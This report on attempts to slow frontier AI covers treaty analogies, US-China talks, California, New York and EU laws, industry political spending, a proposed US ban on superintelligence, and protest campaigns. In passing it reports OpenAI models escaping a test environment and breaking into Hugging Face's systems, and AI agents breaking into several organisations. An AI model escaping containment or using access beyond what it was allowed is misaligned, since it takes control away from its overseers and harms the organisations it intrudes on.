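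Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol affordable. They weren't all ready in 1987, but the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them. Weapons had substitutes as well. Countries with nuclear weapons could do without anthrax, and many American allies decided they didn't need a bomb of their own. Having substitutes is probably the condition that AI meets least well. Narrower AI systems could deliver much of the medical progress, as Grace argued, but not the profits or the military lead that governments expect from the most advanced systems.

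Inspection seems to matter a great deal, judging by the bans on biological weapons (the BWC) and chemical weapons (the CWC). The largest known violation took place under the BWC, which has no inspectors. The comparison isn't clean, since the CWC came after the Cold War and Syria cheated despite its inspectors. Some limits on AI would be easier to inspect than others. Inspectors can count chips much as they count nuclear material, so the computing limits in MIRI's draft resemble nuclear safeguards. Its research ban looks more like the BWC, because a few people in an ordinary building could break it. Illegal training also leaves nothing in the air for scientists on another continent to detect, unlike illegal CFC-11 production.

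The most important difference may be that a treaty on superintelligence would have to make the leading powers give up a technology that they expect to decide which of them will dominate. None of the four treaties did that. The NPT mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb, and the five that already had it kept it. The United States and Russia destroyed enormous stocks of poison gas, but they could still rely on nuclear weapons.

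### Do governments act only after a disaster?

Sceptics point out that nuclear control came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the dates support them. In 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear work. Under this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, it would give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and would not give up its veto over punishments. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. After the Cuban crisis of October 1962, the two governments set up a hotline in June 1963 and banned most kinds of nuclear test that August. The NPT followed in 1968.

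Three treaties are counterexamples to this objection. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put them there, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before they were in common use. But countries gave up fairly little by agreeing to these bans. Advanced AI is much more like the bomb, which is harder to give up, so the objection is a good one, though it relies mostly on a single case.

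The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss, so even that case doesn't show that governments need a catastrophe before they act. A frightening AI incident that kills few people might have the same effect. People who think superintelligence could cause extinction have to hope so, because they don't expect a second chance after a disaster of that kind.

Having a treaty text ready would help when such a moment comes. Syria joined the CWC within four weeks of the Ghouta gas attack of August 2013, under the threat of American air strikes. It could join that quickly because the treaty, the inspectorate and the lists of chemicals already existed. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so draft treaties like MIRI's may be useful even if no government would sign them today.

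### Agreements among many countries

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. Members must assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to complain. The treaty does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems, so it barely covers the training of frontier models.

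The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, was more ambitious but not binding. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and how to enforce those bans. Their suggestions included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission. As of early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, the United States and China have published no such agreement.

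The General Assembly had meanwhile created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose limits on a government. China has long favoured the UN as the place to govern AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes an official initiative of October 2023 that supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI.

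The American position in September 2026 was close to the opposite. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called the technology "super intelligence" in his UN address that month. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. With one of the two essential countries so firmly opposed, the UN is unlikely to produce a limit on training soon, though it can collect evidence and give smaller countries a hearing.

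### What the United States and China have put in writing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this the following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The previous official dialogue was in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another.

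The written commitments date from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

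ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", or SI, wherever the Chinese text has AI. The Trump administration uses SI to mean AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about machines that exceed human ability, despite its name.

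Neither text limits anything. The governments did not promise to delay a model, test one before release or warn each other of a large training run. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but Stan points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. On 19 November Veja reported that the details of the channel were still to come.

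Some have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison favors the channel in one way, since Washington and Moscow set up theirs only after they had nearly gone to war. But a hotline can keep an accident from becoming a war without slowing an arms race, and both nuclear arsenals grew after 1963. Of the modest first steps MIRI has suggested, the two governments have agreed on paper to only one, something like the secure channel between officials.

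Modest talks may still be the right place to start. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren found that American and Chinese officials can keep a dialogue going when it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both sides. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a similar argument that red lines and limits on releases should wait until the parties have rebuilt some trust. The Montreal Protocol partly supports this view, because its members began with a partial cut and then strengthened it. But they could do so quickly because they had already accepted a binding numerical limit, which the AI dialogue lacks.

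### What officials have said since September

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries differ. Shared testing methods would matter for a slowdown because a limit based on dangerous abilities needs tests that both governments trust. But neither government has published a commitment to the exchange he expected.

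Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary did not mention specific limits on military systems.

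The two accounts are compatible. A Chinese defence spokesman had already said in March that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). But nobody outside the meeting knows whether the presidents agreed on a rule or only expressed a shared attitude. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

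A narrower promise from 2024 is better documented. After Joe Biden met Xi in Peru that November, the White House stated in writing that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* (2024) called it a first step and said it was unclear whether more talks would follow. If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding extends that promise to many more kinds of military action, but it still doesn't limit which models either government can train.

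### Does either government want to slow down?

Trump has said fairly clearly that he does not. In September, when Amodei published an essay in favour of a global slowdown, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). In Shenzhen he told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed care.

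Trump sounded somewhat more flexible after the trip. He announced "joint guardrails" with China and told a reporter that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). When NBC asked what he meant by minimal guardrails, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece, *Τραμπ*, 2026). These remarks leave room for testing or incident reports, but they don't suggest a limit on how capable American models may become. On the way back from the same trip, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead".

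China is publicly more supportive of international rules, but that does not mean it supports a slower pace. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its governance. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. The state-run *Global Times* went further and called the essay a Cold War playbook.

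Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation, asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Under present American policy, China would be asked to accept limits and stay behind. MIRI's draft partly addresses this, because countries that join would get supervised access to chips. A treaty would also require Beijing to change its policy of promoting open-source AI, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

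On this evidence, a binding limit on frontier AI is not close. The US bill to ban superintelligence also calls for international agreements, but a president would still have to negotiate them. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

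## What has lobbying achieved, and what has it failed to achieve?

Campaigners can win national or state laws even when treaty talks fail to progress, because these laws don't need other countries' agreement. Since 2024 they have helped to pass laws on frontier AI in California and New York, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own. These laws mostly require developers to disclose their safety plans and report accidents, and none of them limits the size of a training run.

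### How a campaign reaches legislators

Most legislators know little about AI, so campaigners usually start by briefing them. They may also offer draft text, because few legislative offices employ anyone who could define a frontier model. Campaigners also look for allies the legislator already trusts, such as unions or scientists, and ask voters to write to their legislators. Groups with money can help friendly candidates and oppose hostile ones.

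The campaign group ControlAI has used briefings to win support from UK legislators. It is led by Andrea Miotti, who wrote the simpler of the two draft treaties. From late 2024 its staff met members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, explained why some scientists fear that AI could cause human extinction, and asked each member to back a public statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, had met more than 70 legislators by May 2025 and found that most of them knew AI mainly from occasional use of a chatbot. The group also gave voters an online form for writing to their representatives. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

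The campaign probably made it easier for British politicians to talk about extinction in public, but it hasn't produced a law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, before most of the briefings, but its government has still not introduced a bill. Many of the signatories were backbenchers or peers, while the government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons. Politicians also risk very little by signing. It would be much better evidence of influence if some signatories voted against their own party over the missing bill.

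### What the American states kept and what they dropped

California came closest to passing a law that could have blocked a model's release. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 with help from several advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

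Wiener made large concessions to get the bill passed. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. The amended bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor precautions before any harm had happened or was imminent. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

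Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although a smaller one could be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid, and that this might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and much lighter duties, even though his objections seemed to support a broader law.

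Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Before the final vote, Wiener removed a requirement for independent audits. SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and each company decides what to promise in its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers with the heaviest duties.

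New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest clause even later, after the legislature had voted. The bill passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill in December only after the sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways, since developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office will oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

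Illinois's SB 315 (2026) follows the same disclosure model and seems to go further on independent audits. California has also returned to outside checks. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

Two Californian bills take different approaches to outside checks on AI developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Developers could choose a lenient certifier and then use the certificate against people their products had injured. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, but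 as introduced it would not require any developer to hire one. An audit can slow development only if a developer has to pass it before training or releasing a model. Otherwise it just makes the company's claims more believable.

### Stronger powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that provides such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As a last resort, it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

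That last power could slow a developer down, because few companies want to lose so many customers. But it only controls access to the market, so a company could keep training the model in the United States and sell it elsewhere.

Industry had more success against another part of the Act. Companies that sell AI for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to take on new duties in August 2026. The EU has postponed these until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. The delay matters a lot to job applicants but has little effect on frontier development, because the duties concern particular uses.

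| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training threshold (operations) | Could officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | 10²⁶ | Yes, through a court |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ | Yes, within the EU |

### Courts and existing regulators

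Governments can also use existing laws. Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT taken offline in Italy for about a month in 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored the service after changing how it informed users about their data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but the settlement didn't stop it from training new models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The FTC can demand internal documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include misleading customers about safeguards, but it has no general power to limit training compute. Lawsuits and investigations make careless behaviour more expensive, but they mostly come after the harm has happened.

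### The fight over preemption

The AI industry's main aim in Washington has been preemption, a federal rule that would override state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

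President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds. The order can't override a state law by itself, but it can deter states from regulating AI, because defending a law in court is expensive even if the state wins.

Two networks of political groups have spent heavily to influence AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

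An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, points out that both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children, and that they are not complete opposites even on preemption. A national rule could be stricter than SB 53. But Congress might instead block the state laws and put almost nothing in their place. That would do little to speed up AI development today, since the state laws barely slow it, but it would stop campaigners from winning new laws in the states, where they have had the most success.

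### What the money bought

Much of the spending goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed, which tracks the technology industry's political spending, found that Leading the Future copied its structure from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and shares a strategist with it. Both AI networks also have affiliated nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

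Totals for the AI industry's political money differ because they count different things. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Stan cites a count of spending by AI super PACs, which came to $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

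Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee reported much less to the Federal Election Commission. By 14 October it had received $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, including $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding these transfers to what the other committees then spent on advertising would count the same money twice. The affiliated nonprofit may account for part of the difference between the two totals. Promised donations may also account for some of it, since Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

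Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the money from being spent on elections, although Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million himself. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of supporting rules that would benefit its own business. This suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss, because safety rules can be good policy and still be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small one.

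The biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June 2026, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million. Leading the Future helped to keep one supporter of regulation out of Congress, but did not replace him with an opponent of it. The attack may still have been worth the money if it deterred other legislators from writing AI bills, but nobody can measure that effect.

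The networks' advertisements often had little to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Candidates who win because of such advertisements have reason to be grateful to the industry, but no mandate from voters on AI.

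After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. When Sledge analysed the records in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future still spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. The industry's critics also had mixed results. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans supported by Public First lost, though it did better with Democrats. Public First's network also gave $3 million to a committee that supported the congressional campaign of Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

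Republican losses are weak evidence of what AI money can do, because Republicans lost almost everywhere. Elon Musk gave $486 million in this election cycle, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Money seems to have had more effect in low-profile primaries than in a national wave election.

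### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the most ambitious AI bill yet to reach Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it in early September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's office justified the bill partly by citing recent accidents, including one in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

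The bill has a temporary part and a permanent one. The temporary part would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had put safety rules and a review process in force. The pause would apply to systems whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). This threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty but still low for a frontier developer. On that draft's assumptions, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it in about 28 hours.

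After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

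The ban on superintelligence would have no end date. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

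The bill has support from some employees of the companies it would restrict. The Associated Press quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the present path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Both were speaking for themselves.

Even some campaigners who fear superintelligence have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

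Casar acknowledged to reporters that critics in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI's drafters thought the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, and a new government department could easily take longer than that to write its rules. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, which might slow China somewhat, but it does not make the pause depend on them.

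The definitions are another weakness. Existing models already match people on many tests, so "a broad range of domains or tasks" could cover systems on sale today, while a narrow reading would allow almost anything short of a machine that could overthrow the government. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly notes that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. A ban with 20-year sentences needs clearer definitions so that engineers can tell when they are about to commit a crime.

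The length of the pause would also depend on the president, who nominates the heads of departments. A president who wanted to race to build AI could appoint someone to write weak rules quickly and end the pause. One who wanted to stop AI could leave the rules unfinished for years.

Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a simpler measure, a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. Their bill also restricted exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Without this restriction, the moratorium would have given companies a reason to build the same data centres abroad. Inspectors can see a building site far more easily than they can judge whether a model is superintelligent, but a moratorium works slowly, since existing sites keep running and their owners can replace old chips with better ones.

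### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Soon afterwards, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence, the main parts of the Sanders bill. The House and Senate versions, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, were still in committee and will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January. TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next Congress.

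Sanders will almost certainly not have the votes to make the bill law. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and at least 45 in the House, by the Hindustan Times' count. They and their independent allies held 47 Senate seats after the 2024 election, so they should now have about 56, short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, which is unlikely, Sanders would need about 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto.

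Sanders hopes to persuade Trump instead. He told NPR that the president "changes his mind every day" (McQue 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). That is a weak basis for a plan, but smaller measures have better prospects. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. Congress could make that process compulsory without banning anything.

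The new majorities can also investigate, and a president can't veto a subpoena. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has promised a great many subpoenas. Hearings don't slow a training run directly, but they could reveal facts that make a later law easier to pass.

### Why has broad support produced so few limits?

American voters are worried about AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

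None of these questions is about whether the government should halt the training of frontier models. Someone can think AI poses a moderate risk of extinction and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. The exit poll combines AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity bills and noise.

A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines support for a conditional delay with support for a permanent ban. The question also did not mention prison sentences, lost medical benefits or the chance that China would ignore a pause, and support would probably have been lower if it had.

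Weak wording is only part of the explanation, because legislators have sometimes voted for strong rules. California's legislature passed SB 1047, and New York's passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governors Newsom and Hochul then blocked the binding parts. A governor is an easy target for lobbyists, who have to persuade only one person, and both governors had reason to worry that AI companies would move jobs and tax revenue to another state. Trump has the same power over federal bills and objects to regulation more firmly than either governor.

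Industry money probably helped, but it can't be the main reason officials accept disclosure and refuse limits. The Senate rejected preemption almost unanimously in 2025 despite the industry's lobbying, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before either AI super PAC network existed. The fear of losing ground to rivals explains more. Disclosure is a small burden on a company, so a state can require it without much risk that the company will leave.

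AI also competed with other concerns. The Associated Press attributed the Democratic victory mainly to anger about prices, the Iran war and corruption. Politicians may still conclude that regulating AI wins votes. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, called AI the rare issue on which voters of both parties support regulation. Tomorrow Together, the group covered in the article, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation. Some Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have also moved away from Trump's position. If both parties compete for these voters in 2028, a binding federal law will become more likely, though a promise to regulate AI could easily end in another disclosure law.

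## Have protests and local campaigns slowed AI?

Protests against frontier AI have rarely drawn more than a few hundred people, and there is little sign that they have changed any company's plans. Local campaigns against data centres are far larger and have stopped some projects, though most participants worry about electricity bills, water and noise rather than superintelligence.

### What the protest groups ask for

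Joep Meindertsma, who owns a software company, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a pause in frontier AI development and now has many chapters and a separate American organisation led by Holly Elmore. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI keeps to lawful methods. Its essay *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes protest and dialogue as ways to bring citizens, politicians and the industry together.

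PauseAI sometimes asks for something much smaller than a pause. In mid-2025 its activists held a mock trial near Google DeepMind's London office. Tech Times' *Google DeepMind Slammed by Protesters Over Broken AI Safety Promise* (2025) explains that Google had promised in 2024 to have outsiders test its models and to report the results in detail. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model and named no outside testers. A promise like this is easy to check, but keeping it would hardly slow Google down.

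Stop AI wants a permanent, international ban on AI development. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started it in 2024 after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to break the law. Stop AI has used blockades as well as ordinary protests. Both Stop AI and PauseAI reject violence.

A third campaign, Stop the AI Race, organised by former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, asks the chief executive of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory "credibly does the same". The demand fits Grace's toy game, in which copying the rival is the best move when disaster is about as likely as not. Companies also risk little by accepting it, because the condition may never be met. Somebody would have to decide whether every major laboratory, including those in China, had stopped, a problem that treaty drafters try to solve with inspections.

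Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported in July that the companies had not directly answered the demand. The campaign's website cites a January interview in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, replied "I think so" to a question about a collective pause, but that reply falls short of a public commitment.

### Marches, hunger strikes and a jail sentence

The marches have grown, from a very low base.

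| Date | Organisers and city | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | 300 at its peak, 500 over the whole day |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Between a few dozen and about 200 |
| July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Between 200 and 400 |
| November 2026 | Pause AI UK, London | Hundreds |

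The organisers supplied the higher figures for the February and March marches. Financial Express reports about 400 protesters in July, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites a lower estimate from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes the November march. Campaigners took their demands for stronger safeguards to Downing Street in September, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

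Three men went on hunger strike in September 2025. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted the company to stop endangering lives and use its resources to end the race through international negotiations, and he wanted to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that Trazzi stopped within days, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), Reichstadter lasted 30 days and heard nothing from Amodei.

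Stop AI held its best-known blockade on Saturday 22 February 2025, when members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue on a public pavement a few feet away, but prosecutors said they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Chaining the front door on a weekend is unlikely to have delayed any research.

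One of the protesters, a retired teacher, Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, the defence generally requires an emergency and no reasonable lawful alternative. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury rejected the defence and convicted her of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed one, interference with a business, on free-speech grounds.

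Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the group was already shifting its attention from the companies to the city's legislators, who Kaufmyn thinks must be the ones to stop AI.

The jail sentence brought Stop AI more attention than the group usually gets. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference before the trial, but the *Guardian* covered the jailing in August, and NDTV reported it in India under the title *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. Civil disobedience often aims for this kind of publicity. Even so, Stop AI gathered only about 20 people when it announced the sentence.

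In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay its next model by at least six weeks, which is the closest any company has come to what the protesters want. The decision followed more than three years of protests, but it also followed break-ins by AI agents at several organisations and Amodei's September essay in favour of a slowdown, so the protesters can claim at most a small part of the credit.

### The much larger fight over data centres

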